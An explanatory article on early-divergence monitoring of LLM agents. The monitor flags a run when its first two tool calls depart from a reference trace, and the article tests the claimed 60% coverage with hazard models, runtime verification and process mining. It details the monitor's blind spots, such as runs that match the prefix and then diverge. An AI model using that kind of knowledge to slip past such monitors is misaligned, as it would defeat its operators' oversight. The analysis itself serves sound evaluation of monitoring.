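# Early-divergence monitoring: checking an agent's first tool calls against a reference trace

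## What is checked, and against what

Early-divergence monitoring checks an AI agent while it works by comparing its first one or two tool calls with the ones it normally makes on the same task. If they do not match, the monitor flags the run. An agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by sending requests, known as tool calls, to other software, such as a mail search, a database or a calendar. The same agent often takes different routes through the same task. The independent researcher Abel Yagubyan proposed this check in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), after an experiment in which 60% of the first differences between repeated runs fell within the first two steps.

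The check measures whether an agent's first tool calls differ from the reference trace, not whether the agent completes its task, which is what people who deploy agents mostly care about. An agent can depart from its usual sequence of calls and still complete the task, or follow that sequence exactly and book the wrong day. Evidence about where repeated runs first differ therefore does not settle where failing runs go wrong, or vice versa.

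### The agent loop

The example used here is a task from Yagubyan's benchmark in which the agent must find an email from Acme Corp, look up its sender, Dave, and schedule a one-hour meeting with him for March 4 at 3 pm.

The model starts with this request, some general instructions and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. It can answer in plain text or write a tool call, which is a structured request to use one of the tools. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, the model never runs anything itself. Outside code carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. The model then processes the longer conversation and writes either another call or a final answer. In the example, the mail search returns Dave's message, the model requests Dave's contact details, and once it has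 them it requests a new calendar event. When it has no more calls to make, it writes a sentence or two for the user and the loop ends. Yagubyan capped the loop at ten rounds.

A tool call for the middle step looks roughly like this:

```
{"name": "get_contact", "input": {"name": "Dave"}}
```

The tool call format in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* includes the tool's name, its arguments (the values passed to the tool), and an id that pairs the call with its result. The id is unique to each call, so only the name and arguments are useful for comparing runs.

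A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the request to the final response, and a trace is the ordered record of the tool calls in that run. Yagubyan writes a trace as $\tau = (c_1, \dots, c_n)$, where each call $c_i = (\text{name}_i, \mathbf{a}_i)$ has a tool name and a set of arguments. The reference trace is what a new run should match, either a single earlier trace or the usual tool sequence over several. The first $k$ calls of a trace are its prefix, and a prefix check is a monitor that compares only the prefix. Yagubyan's procedure uses $k = 2$.

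### Three layers at which runs can differ

Here are two runs of the meeting task, invented for illustration but using the benchmark's tools.

| Step | Tool name (both runs) | Arguments, run A | Arguments, run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search_emails | query = "Acme Corp" | query = "Acme" |
| 2 | get_contact | name = "Dave" | name = "Dave" |
| 3 | create_calendar_event | title = "Meeting with Dave"; date = 2026-03-04; time = 15:00; duration = 60; attendees = Dave's address | title = "Acme Corp meeting"; date = 2026-03-04; time = 15:00; duration = 60; attendees = Dave's address |

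Run A ends with "Your meeting with Dave is on March 4 at 3 pm", and run B ends with "I have put an hour with Dave in your calendar for Wednesday afternoon".

Yagubyan distinguishes a structural layer (the sequence of tool names), an argument layer (the inputs to each call) and an output layer (the text that the user reads). Runs A and B match in the structural layer and differ in the other two. Whether they diverge depends on the matching rule, which defines when two calls count as the same. If only the names have to match, A and B never diverge. If the arguments have to match too, their first divergence, the earliest step at which they differ, is step 1.

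In this example the difference is harmless as long as the shorter query still finds Dave's email, but such differences are not always harmless. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of a coding agent on the same change to Django, a web framework. Both runs began by calling the same tool, a command shell. One searched a single file, which led to a patch in the wrong place and a failed task. The other searched a whole directory, which led to a working fix. Comparing only tool names would not detect the difference at that first call.

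### Two scores for agreement

To measure how far repeated runs agree, Yagubyan defines one score for names and one for arguments. Tool Sequence Similarity (TSS) builds on edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. With $\mathbf{s}^{(j)}$ for the sequence of tool names in run $j$, and $N$ runs in all,

$$\text{TSS} = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{j<j'} \left(1 - \frac{\text{EditDist}(\mathbf{s}^{(j)}, \mathbf{s}^{(j')})}{\max(|\mathbf{s}^{(j)}|, |\mathbf{s}^{(j')}|)}\right).$$

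TSS is the average similarity over every pair of runs, where similarity is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer trace. Runs A and B have the same three names in the same order, so the distance is 0 and TSS is 1.

Argument Consistency (AC) lines up two traces by step number and asks what share of the key-value pairs they have in common. If $F(c)$ is the set of key-value pairs in call $c$, the overlap of two calls $c$ and $d$ is

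$$J(c, d) = \frac{|F(c) \cap F(d)|}{|F(c) \cup F(d)|},$$

the number of pairs that they share divided by the number of distinct pairs in the two together. AC is the plain average of $J$ over every combination of two runs and a step that both runs reach.

For A and B, step 1 scores 0 because the two queries are different strings, and the formula gives no credit for similarity. Step 2 scores 1. At step 3 the runs share four pairs and each has its own title, so the union has six pairs and the score is 4/6. The average is $(0 + 1 + 2/3)/3 = 5/9$, or about 0.56, even though the two runs did the same thing for the user and score 1 on the other measure.

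We can add a run C that takes Dave's address straight from the email, skips the contact lookup, and otherwise makes the same calls as run A. Its trace has two tool names, and one insertion turns it into A's or B's, so C scores $1 - 1/3 = 2/3$ against each of them. TSS over all three runs is $(1 + 2/3 + 2/3)/3 \approx 0.78$. AC over the three runs falls much further, to 8/21, or about 0.38. C's calendar event is identical to A's, but it is at step 2, so the formula compares it with A's contact lookup and finds no overlap. AC for A and C alone is therefore 1/2. One limitation Yagubyan lists is that AC aligns calls by step number, so a missing call also counts as a disagreement about arguments.

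The formula also has a smaller problem in the other direction. Yagubyan assumes that calls to different tools never share a key-value pair, but the formula ignores the tool's name. Applied literally, it would give a perfect score of 1 to a mail search and a contact search that both carried query = "Dave".

Both scores describe a set of runs, but a single new run can be scored by pairing it with the reference. A prefix check is cruder because it only checks whether the first two calls match. If run A is the reference and calls match when their names match, B passes and C fails at its second call.

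### Why the same request gives different runs

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

$T$ is the temperature. The lower it is, the more the probability concentrates on the top-scoring token. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats.

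*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, gives an example of a customer-support agent with four candidate actions, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The table assigns the same scores to four possible opening calls in the meeting task and adds a column for the chance that two independent runs make the same call, which is the sum of the calls' squared probabilities.

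| $T$ | search_emails | search_contacts | get_contact | list_calendar_events | Two runs choose alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.47 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.32 |

At a temperature of 1, two runs make different first calls more than half the time, even though the mail search is clearly the most likely call in both. These numbers are only illustrative. Given a plain instruction like "find the email", a model would presumably assign the mail search a much higher probability, and a real tokenizer splits such tool names into several tokens. But the temperature is realistic. Yagubyan chose 1.0 because most providers use it as the default, and the aim was to measure agents as people deploy them.

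One different token can change everything after it, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. In a chatbot, this may only change the wording. An agent adds a second loop, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, because the tokens form a tool call and the call's result goes into the next round. If a search for "Acme" returns three emails where "Acme Corp" returned one, the model writes its second call from different input.

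Setting the temperature to 0, so that the software always takes the top-scoring token, does not eliminate variation between runs. Anthropic warns developers that output can still vary, and the two Django runs above ended in opposite results even though both used temperature 0. Some newer models no longer support the setting. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same removal for Claude Sonnet 5.

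The variation that remains at temperature 0 comes from arithmetic. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the sum. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Inside a language model the discrepancies are usually tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one is chosen. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) shows an example. In one answer, the token "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. In another answer to the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two texts differed from that token on.

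Yuan and colleagues attribute changes in the order of additions between identical requests to the parallel threads on a graphics chip, whose scheduling can decide which numbers the chip adds first. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejects that explanation for ordinary text generation, on the ground that the same computation on the same inputs gives bit-for-bit equal results every time. In its account, the order changes because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch varies with demand, and the fast routines add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes.

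The lab's test supports this. It sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. With routines that keep the same order of addition at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The test covered only one prompt and one model, but it is hard to see what else could explain the result. These routines are slower. In a separate trial, the lab needed 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Only whoever runs the server can switch to them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for serving models on one's own hardware, but customers of a hosted model are limited to what the provider offers.

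Other causes lie outside the model. A second email from Acme may arrive between Monday's run and Tuesday's, a contact database may time out, or the provider may update the model. Hydari and Iqbal also count changes in the prompt's contents, such as stored memories or the list of available tools. No tool has returned anything before a run's first call, so tool results can affect only later calls, while a change in the prompt can affect the first call too. Yagubyan removed this kind of variation by using simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, but it remains when a monitor is used in a real office.

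### The proposal

In Yagubyan's procedure, the operator runs the agent several times on each type of task before deployment to establish a reference tool sequence. Yagubyan does not specify how many runs this takes or what to do when their sequences differ, though the most common sequence would be a natural choice. In production, the monitor compares the first two tool calls of each run with the reference and flags the run if they deviate. Either a person then reviews the run or the agent tries again. Yagubyan does not spell out the matching rule, but the phrase "tool sequence" suggests that the monitor compares only tool names. Other matching rules and other kinds of reference are possible.

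For the meeting task, the reference would be search_emails, get_contact, create_calendar_event. A run passes if it starts with a mail search and a contact lookup, regardless of its later calls. If it instead starts by listing the calendar, the monitor flags it after that first call.

The method's appeal is mostly practical. Comparing two short records takes almost no compute, and the compute per step does not grow with the length of the run. The usual alternative is to judge whether the agent's output makes sense, which Yagubyan describes as often expensive or infeasible while the agent is running. The operator also doesn't need correctness labels, meaning verdicts on whether each earlier run succeeded, because the reference records only what the agent usually does. Yagubyan still expects the comparison to be informative about failure, because in the experiment an agent was right more often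 on tasks where its tool sequences agreed.

The check also finishes early. In a run of thirty calls, it ends with twenty-eight still to come, which leaves time to stop the agent before it spends more money or sends a message that can't be unsent. A tool call is only a request until outside code carries it out, so a monitor can in principle make the comparison first and hold back a call that deviates. In run C the deviating call creates the calendar event, so a monitor that checked only after execution would flag the call only after the meeting was in the calendar.

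## What the first few calls can and cannot show: probability and logic

Checking the first two calls is worthwhile only if they show a good part of what the operator wants to catch. Yagubyan found 60% of first differences in those calls. But some first differences would occur there even if the start of a run were no more variable than the rest, and on a short task most of them easily could.

### A baseline for "early"

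Suppose that at every step, two runs that have agreed so far have the same chance $h$ of differing. This is a constant-hazard model, where the hazard is the chance that an event happens at a given step if it has not happened before. In the earlier example with four possible opening calls, two runs at a temperature of 1 made the same call 47% of the time, so $h$ is 0.53 at that step.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same model to an agent's failure, and counted in minutes of human working time instead of steps. A constant chance of failing in each minute explained fairly well why agents succeed less often on longer tasks. Ord also suggested using the model as a baseline for measuring departures, and this section uses it that way, without assuming that agents follow it.

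For two runs to differ for the first time at step $i$, they must agree $i-1$ times and then differ, which has probability $(1-h)^{i-1}h$. The chance that they differ somewhere in the first $k$ steps is 1 minus the chance that they agree $k$ times in a row, or $1-(1-h)^k$. For a whole trace of length $L$ it is $1-(1-h)^L$. The share of first divergences that fall within the first $k$ steps is therefore

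$$\frac{1-(1-h)^k}{1-(1-h)^L}.$$

When $h$ is small, the numerator is close to $kh$ and the denominator to $Lh$, so the share tends to $k/L$ and first divergences spread evenly over the trace. A larger $h$ pushes the share above $k/L$, because a pair that parts at step 1 can no longer part for the first time at step 10. For $k = 2$ the formula gives:

| Trace length $L$ | Hazard $h$ | Pairs that differ within two steps | Pairs that differ at all | Share of first divergences within two steps |
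|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 36% | 49% | 74% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 36% | 99% | 36% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 9.8% | 64% | 15% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 9.8% | 92% | 11% |

Short traces make divergence look early even when the first steps are no riskier than later ones. In the top row, every step is equally risky, but about three quarters of first divergences fall within the first two steps because the trace has only three. With the same hazard and twenty steps, the share drops to 36%. If a trace has only two calls, the share is 100% for any agent that ever diverges.

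A fairer measure is the hazard at each step, which is the fraction of pairs still agreeing when they reach step $i$ that differ there. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this kind of model for another event, the step at which an agent first makes a claim that ends its episode. Agents that never claim stay in the count until the episode stops at step 20. The same method works for divergence. A pair of three-call traces that agree throughout counts as agreeing at steps 1, 2 and 3 and then leaves the data, so short traces no longer distort the results.

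### When tasks differ

The hazard can fall from step to step even if agents are no more variable at the start. In a set of twenty-call tasks, for example, half might be vague, with a hazard of 0.5 at every step, and half clear, with a hazard of 0.02. At step 1, 26% of pairs differ. By step 10, nearly all the pairs on vague tasks have already diverged, and only about 2% of the pairs still in agreement differ at that step. The pooled hazard falls to less than a tenth of its starting value, although each task's hazard stays the same. In this mixture, 59% of first divergences occur within the first two steps, compared with 16% if every task had the same hazard and as many pairs diverged overall.

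In *Heterogeneity's ruses*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) described this effect in populations of people, animals and machines. The individuals at highest risk leave first, so the population's pattern can differ a lot from that of any individual in it. They warned that policies based on the population's pattern may be wrong if they depend on how individuals respond. A prefix check has a similar problem. Across the whole mixture, 59% of first divergences would fall within the prefix, but the share would be 75% on the vague tasks and 12% on the clear ones. An operator whose tasks are all clear would get much less from the check than the average suggests.

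Research on agent failure has had the same difficulty. Ord noted in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks would make a constant hazard appear to decline. According to Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has since concluded that agents' hazard rates do decline as a task goes on. Zhao argues that the usual data cannot show this, because a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task can produce the same curve of success against task length.

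Repeated runs of the same task help show how much tasks differ in difficulty, since two runs succeed or fail together more often when the differences are large. Zhao used repeated runs to reanalyse results from METR, a research organisation that compares agents' success with the time people need for the same tasks. Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, Zhao found evidence against an average hazard that stays level or falls, but only under assumptions that cannot be verified from the data.

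Divergence should be easier to study than failure, because a trace shows the step at which two runs diverge, while METR's data show only whether each run succeeded. With enough runs of one task, a researcher can estimate the hazard of divergence at each step without mixing data from different tasks.

### Pairs, groups and references

The share of early divergences also depends on how many runs the researcher compares at once. Suppose an agent has a usual action at each step and each run departs from it with probability 0.1, independently of the others. With ten runs, the chance that at least one departs at a given step is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. The chance that a given pair differs at that step is between 18%, the chance that exactly one of them departs, and $1 - 0.9^2$, or 19%, the chance that at least one does, because both may depart in the same way.

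The constant-hazard formula turns these chances into very different shares for the same agent on the same twenty-step task:

| What counts as a divergence | Chance at each step | Share of first divergences within two steps |
|---|---|---|
| A run departs from the usual action | 10% | 22% |
| Two given runs differ | 18–19% | 33–35% |
| Any of ten runs differs from the others | 65% | 88% |

Studies use both kinds of comparison. Yagubyan defines the divergence point as the step at which a pair of traces first differs. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran question-answering agents ten times per question and recorded the earliest step at which the runs took different actions, which is a group definition. Mehta also recorded the average agreement between pairs at each step. A group result changes with the number of runs even if the agent stays the same. With twenty runs,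 the 65% in the example would become 88%. Percentages from the two definitions are therefore not comparable.

A production monitor compares one new run with a reference. If the reference is the agent's usual sequence, the top row of the table applies. If it is a single earlier run, the pairwise chance applies, because that run may also have departed from the usual sequence. This nearly doubles the mismatch rate at each step, which is a good reason to build the reference from several runs.

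How early two runs diverge also depends on whether steps are counted in tokens or tool calls. Bjarnason and colleagues compared coding agents token by token and found that the first difference always came within the first 1% of the run. For one pairing of model and agent program, DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median position was the fifth token at a temperature of 1.0 and the fifty-sixth at temperature 0. A constant hazard of 13% per token would also separate half of all pairs by the fifth token, however long the run, so an early median does not by itself show that the hazard is higher at the start. A run contains thousands of tokens, and each is another chance to differ. The reasoning in two runs can also be worded differently from the fifth token on while the tool calls, which are all that a prefix check compares, stay the same.

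### Coverage of what?

A claim that a check "catches 60%" is incomplete without stating what the 60% is a share of. It could be first divergences, diverging runs, failures or the total variation in the agent's behaviour, and a figure measured for one does not carry over to the others. Yagubyan measured 60% of first divergences but then described the two-call monitor as capturing 60% of all behavioural variance.

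When a researcher compares each run with one fixed reference, each diverging run has one first divergence, so counting divergences is the same as counting diverging runs. When the researcher compares every pair of runs instead, the share of divergences that occur early can differ from the share of runs that depart early. Suppose that, in ten runs of a task, three leave the usual route at step 1 and three leave it later, each in a different way. Half of the six diverging runs depart early. Of the 45 possible pairs, 24 contain an early departer and differ at step 1, and another 15 contain a late departer and differ later. Early divergences therefore make up 24 of 39, or 62%. The share is higher than half because an early departer differs at step 1 from all nine other runs, while a late departer can differ at a later step only from the six runs that made the same first call.

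Predicting failures requires information that no comparison of traces contains. Suppose 1,000 runs of a three-call task depart from the reference with a hazard of 0.2, as in the top row of the first table. Suppose also, using invented failure rates, that a run fails 30% of the time if it departs at any step and 10% of the time if it never does. The two-call check then flags 360 runs, of which 108 fail. Another 128 runs depart at the third call, and about 38 of them fail. About 51 of the 512 runs that never depart also fail. The check catches 74% of the diverging runs but only 55% of the failures, and 252 of its 360 flags are false alarms. No choice of $k$ would catch the 51 failures that follow the reference to the end. Such failures occurred on some of Mehta's questions, where the agents took much the same route every time and still got the answer wrong.

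The best argument for equating total variation with first divergences is that each call's result feeds into the next call, so later differences follow from the first one. Yagubyan writes that early divergence propagates through later steps, Mehta writes that the first search query largely determines the rest of the route, and Bjarnason and colleagues expect cascading effects as runs get longer. If every later difference is a consequence of the first, a monitor that catches the first has, in a sense, caught the rest.

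The argument probably holds for many runs, but even then, the percentage of first divergences that occur early need not match the percentage of variation they account for, because some divergences lead to more variation than others. In twenty-step traces with a hazard of 0.05 per step, for example, 15% of first divergences fall within the first two steps. If two runs differ at every step from the point where they diverge, these early divergences account for 24% of all differing steps, because more of the run remains. If the early divergences are instead just two wordings of the same search, after which the runs rejoin for good, while later ones persist to the end, the early ones account for less than 2% of differing steps, though they are still 15% of first divergences.

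Later differences can also arise separately from the first one. Runs A and B in the meeting example differed first in the search query and later in the event's title. If both searches returned the same email, the different queries probably contributed little to the different titles, and making the first calls identical would not make the titles match. An experiment could show how often this happens by forcing runs to share their first two calls, letting them continue freely, and measuring how much variation remains.

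### What a prefix can prove

Runtime verification, which checks a program against a formal rule while the program is running, gives a precise account of what the beginning of a run can establish. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart give the monitor three possible verdicts. The verdict is false if every possible continuation of the run breaks the rule (a bad prefix), true if every continuation satisfies it (a good prefix), and inconclusive otherwise. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) include a proof that later observations cannot change a verdict of true or false.

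Suppose an agent must never email anyone outside the company. Once it sends such an email, the prefix is bad and no later call can repair it. Until then the verdict is inconclusive, because the next call might break the rule. So for a prohibition, a prefix can prove that the agent has broken the rule, but not that it will keep it. The reverse is true of requirements. If the agent must email Dave at some point, a prefix can prove that it has done so, but not that it never will. Much of this theory assumes endless runs, but agent runs end, and *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) adapts the verdicts to finite traces. Once a run ends, no later call can change whether the agent emailed Dave, so the verdict is definite.

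A prefix check tests the rule that a run matches the reference from its first call to its last. A mismatch in either of the first two calls shows that the run has broken this rule, whatever it does later. If both calls match, the run may still diverge later, unless it ends there. *AgentDiff* (2026) also describes runs that open with the same action while their reasoning is already diverging, so a matching prefix doesn't guarantee that a run is safe.

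An early mismatch also doesn't prove that a run will fail, because a run can complete the task without matching the reference. Run C in the meeting example skipped the contact lookup, so by its second call it could no longer match the reference, but it still booked the right meeting. The mismatch would prove a failure only if the task's rules required the lookup.

Process mining, the study of business processes through the records they leave in computer systems, has a method closer to the prefix check. Conformance checking compares recorded cases, such as insurance claims, with a model of how the process should go. In *Online conformance checking* (2017), van Zelst, Bolt and colleagues set out to do this while a case was still open. They start from an alignment, which pairs recorded activities with steps in the model. Each activity without a matching step counts as one deviation, as does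 each step in the model that the case skipped.

An ordinary alignment raises false alarms when applied to an unfinished case. In one example, a customer requests compensation for concert tickets and a clerk registers the request. The process model still requires a ticket check, a decision, and a payment or rejection, so the alignment counts three missing steps although nobody has done anything wrong. A prefix-alignment requires only that the process can still reach its end from the current point, so it counts no missing steps.

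van Zelst and colleagues prove that the lowest cost of a prefix never exceeds the lowest cost of the completed case. The idea is simple. Take the best alignment of the completed case and cut it off where the prefix ends. What remains is a valid alignment of the prefix, and since costs are never negative, it costs no more than the whole. The best alignment of the prefix can only be cheaper still. A cost above 0 therefore guarantees a real deviation from the model, and later events cannot cancel it. A cost of 0 carries no such guarantee, and a case that stops halfway and never resumes keeps its cost of 0 forever.

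In the meeting task, run C's first two calls already contain one deviation, the skipped lookup, so the completed run must have at least one. Runs A and B have no deviations after two calls, but a run that began the same way and later deleted the calendar would also have none at that point. The guaranteed minimum holds only relative to the model that the operator supplies. The ticket model allows clerks to examine a request and check the ticket in either order, so neither order counts as a deviation. A reference with one fixed sequence would treat one of the orders as a mismatch.

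A matching prefix is weaker evidence that the whole run will match the reference when more of the run remains. Raun, Nielsen and colleagues (2023) point out in *C-3PA* that a case that conforms after a few events is more likely to deviate later than one that is nearly finished. Their software therefore reports an estimate of the remaining length next to the alignment. Under the constant-hazard model, a run that has passed a two-call check departs from the reference later with probability $1-(1-h)^{L-2}$. This probability is 20% for a three-call run with a hazard of 0.2, 60% for a twenty-call run with a hazard of 0.05, and 91% for a fifty-call run with the same hazard of 0.05.

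## The experiment behind the two-call rule

The 60% figure comes from 1,140 runs of six language models on 19 small office tasks. Most of these tasks need only one or two tools, so the first two calls make up a large part of a typical run.

### Tasks, tools and models

Yagubyan wrote the tasks in five categories. Four tasks involve data retrieval, such as finding Alice's address and emailing her about a change of time. Four involve scheduling, three involve calculations on a product inventory, and four chain several tools together, like the Acme meeting. The last four are deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow."

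The agents had ten simulated tools, covering contacts, calendar, email, products, weather, arithmetic and notes. Every run started with the same short prompt, which told the model to work accurately and efficiently and to call tools only when necessary.

The experiment tested six models from 2024 and 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model attempted each task ten times at a temperature of 1.0. Each pairing of a model with a task is a condition, which gives 114 conditions. Yagubyan excluded Claude Haiku 3.5 because more than 15% of its tool-call responses were malformed, and left OpenAI's o1 out of the averages because it has no temperature setting. The o1 results also covered only seven tasks.

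Ten runs give a fairly rough measure of one condition. TSS values from the two halves of a condition's runs correlated at only 0.66, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and Yagubyan recommends at least 30 runs in future work. The experiment also used only one temperature and one prompt, which Yagubyan lists as limitations. A prompt that asked for a plan first, or showed worked examples, might change how often an agent varies its opening calls.

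### Tool order is steadier than arguments

Across all conditions, tool sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency averaged 0.69.

| Model | TSS | AC | Different tool sequences in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
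| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |

TSS was higher than AC for every model and in every category of task, which makes this the best supported result in the study. It also supports using tool sequences to build a reference trace. For five of the six models, ten runs of a task produced only about two different tool sequences on average, so one sequence was usually clearly the most common. The wording of the final answer would be useless as a reference, since fewer than 5% of final answers matched exactly.

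The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because the two scores are not equally strict. TSS gives partial credit for sequences that nearly match, and the agent chooses tool names from a list of only ten. AC gives no credit for a near match, even though a search query can take any form. AC also falls to 0 at any step where two runs call different tools, so it partly measures the same variation as TSS. For instance, if 15% of the compared steps had different tools, an AC of 0.69 would mean an overlap of 0.81 at the steps where the tools agreed.

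Yagubyan suggests that training causes the pattern, because models probably see many examples of the same kind of task solved with the same tools but different names, dates and queries. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the training, so it cannot test it.

### Vague requests

AC averaged 0.52 on the four vague tasks and 0.72 on the other fifteen. The gap in TSS was smaller, with averages of 0.79 and 0.89. Yagubyan concludes that clarifying a request improves consistency more than switching models does, and advises developers to clarify first.

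The numbers behind that comparison are on different scales. For vagueness, Yagubyan gives Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is 0.74 for AC. For the choice of model, the figure is $\eta^2$, the share of all variation that lies between groups, which is 0.08. A $d$ can be converted to an $\eta^2$ if we know the fractions $p$ and $q$ of conditions in the two groups:

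$$\eta^2 = \frac{d^2}{d^2 + 1/(pq)}.$$

With $p = 4/19$ and $q = 15/19$, the vagueness effect on AC is 0.08, the same as the model effect. For TSS, vagueness accounts for about 5% of the variation and the choice of model for 15%, largely because Llama is much less consistent than the others. Some of the model effect is due to chance, since six or seven groups would differ a little even if the models were alike, and for AC the model effect is not statistically significant. But the model seems to matter more than the wording of the request for the order of tools, which a prefix check compares.

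Four vague tasks is also a small sample. The significance test treats six models on the same task as six independent observations, although a task that confuses one model may well confuse the others. Yagubyan acknowledges that a statistical model with an effect for each task would be more appropriate, and that each category needs at least ten tasks.

The general direction has some independent support. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, found that 37% of successful runs contained a deviation under detailed instructions, compared with 46% under concise ones.

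### Is 60% early?

Yagubyan found that 60% of first divergences occurred in steps 1 and 2, and that the average first divergence occurred at step 2.2. The constant-hazard model, which assumes that the first two steps are no more variable than later ones, gives a baseline for judging these figures.

The task list gives the minimum set of tools for each task. Three tasks need one tool, ten need two, four need three and two need four. The traces were only slightly longer than these minimums. The ten tasks rated hard need an average of 2.7 tools and took an average of 3.0 calls, while the three easy ones need 1.7 and took 1.9.

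Suppose, then, that a run usually calls each required tool once and stops. Stopping counts as a decision too, because if one run ends after two calls and another makes a third, they first differ at step 3. A two-tool task therefore has three steps at which runs can diverge. The 19 tasks have 62 such steps between them, and 38 of the 62 are a first or second step. If the hazard is small and constant, first divergences are spread evenly over all 62, so 61% of them fall within the first two steps. A larger hazard raises that share:

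| | Share of first divergences in steps 1–2 | Average step |
|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan's result | 60% | 2.2 |
| Constant hazard close to 0 | 61% | 2.2 |
| Constant hazard of 0.1 | 66% | 2.1 |
| Constant hazard of 0.2 | 71% | 2.0 |

The near-perfect match in the second row is partly luck, because real runs repeat calls and some tasks vary more than others. If every run made one extra call, the baseline would be 47% with a hazard close to 0 and 59% with a hazard of 0.2, so the observed 60% would be slightly high. The actual traces were much closer to the minimum than that, so the result is about what we should expect if agents vary no more at the start than later.

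The preprint has a chart of first divergences by step but not the distribution of trace lengths, which a proper test would need. Yagubyan says the raw traces are public. With them, it would be simple to count the pairs that agree up to each step and calculate the fraction that diverge there.

A two-call check on these 19 tasks would cover the same share of first divergences whether or not early calls are riskier than later ones. The explanation for the 60% matters when someone applies the rule to longer tasks, where an early warning would save the most. Coverage might stay high on those tasks if early calls really are riskier, but it falls as tasks get longer if the 60% only reflects short traces. In the earlier example of twenty-call traces with a hazard of 0.05, coverage was 15%.

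On 13 of the 19 tasks, the expected sequence has only two calls, so checking the first two gives little early warning. For example, when an agent emails Alice, its second call sends the message. A monitor could still hold back that call, but doing so would save no later work.

The simulated tools may also have raised the share of divergence that occurred early. Yagubyan notes that they could make agents look more consistent than they would be in practice. In an office with a busy inbox, tool results would change between runs and cause more divergence overall. More of it would probably occur at later steps, because changing results cannot affect a run's first call.

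### What counts as a difference

The 60% also depends on a matching rule that Yagubyan does not state. The preprint defines the divergence point using whole traces, which include arguments, so on a literal reading a different search query counts as a divergence. But the proposed monitor seems to compare only tool names.

If the 60% includes differences in arguments, a monitor that compares only tool names would miss some of the cases it counts. Two runs that open with searches for "Acme" and "Acme Corp" would count towards the 60%, but the monitor would pass both. A monitor could compare arguments as well, but with an average AC of 0.69 it would flag many runs, often for differences that Yagubyan considers harmless. If the 60% covers only names, it fits the monitor but leaves out arguments, where agents varied most.

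The figure does not support the statement that the check captures "60% of all behavioral variance" on either reading. Yagubyan's framework has three layers of behaviour, and comparing tool names detects nothing in two of them. Even within tool order, the share of first divergences need not match the share of variation that follows from them.

Yagubyan also writes that checking two calls "suffices to flag most inconsistent runs". But the experiment counted pairs of runs, and counting pairs can overstate the share of runs that depart early, as in the earlier example of ten runs. 60% of pairs could correspond to about half of the inconsistent runs, or fewer.

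### Consistency and correctness

A monitor that catches differences is useful mainly if those differences are related to failure. Yagubyan scored all 1,140 runs with an automatic rubric and found 77.1% of them correct. Runs were correct 90.2% of the time in conditions with a TSS of at least 0.90, and 61.2% of the time in the rest. The correlation between TSS and correctness was 0.32, so TSS accounts for about 10% of the variation in correctness. The correlation for arguments was 0.12, which is not statistically significant.

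Some of this result is built into the rubric, which penalises missing tools directly, so runs that use different tools will tend to get different scores. A run passes only if it calls every required tool, its key arguments match certain patterns, and its final answer contains the expected kind of content. A run that skips a required tool therefore fails even if the user gets what they asked for. In the Acme task, the rubric requires a mail search, a contact lookup and a new calendar event, in that order. Run C would fail because it took Dave's address from the email instead of looking it up, even though it booked the right meeting.

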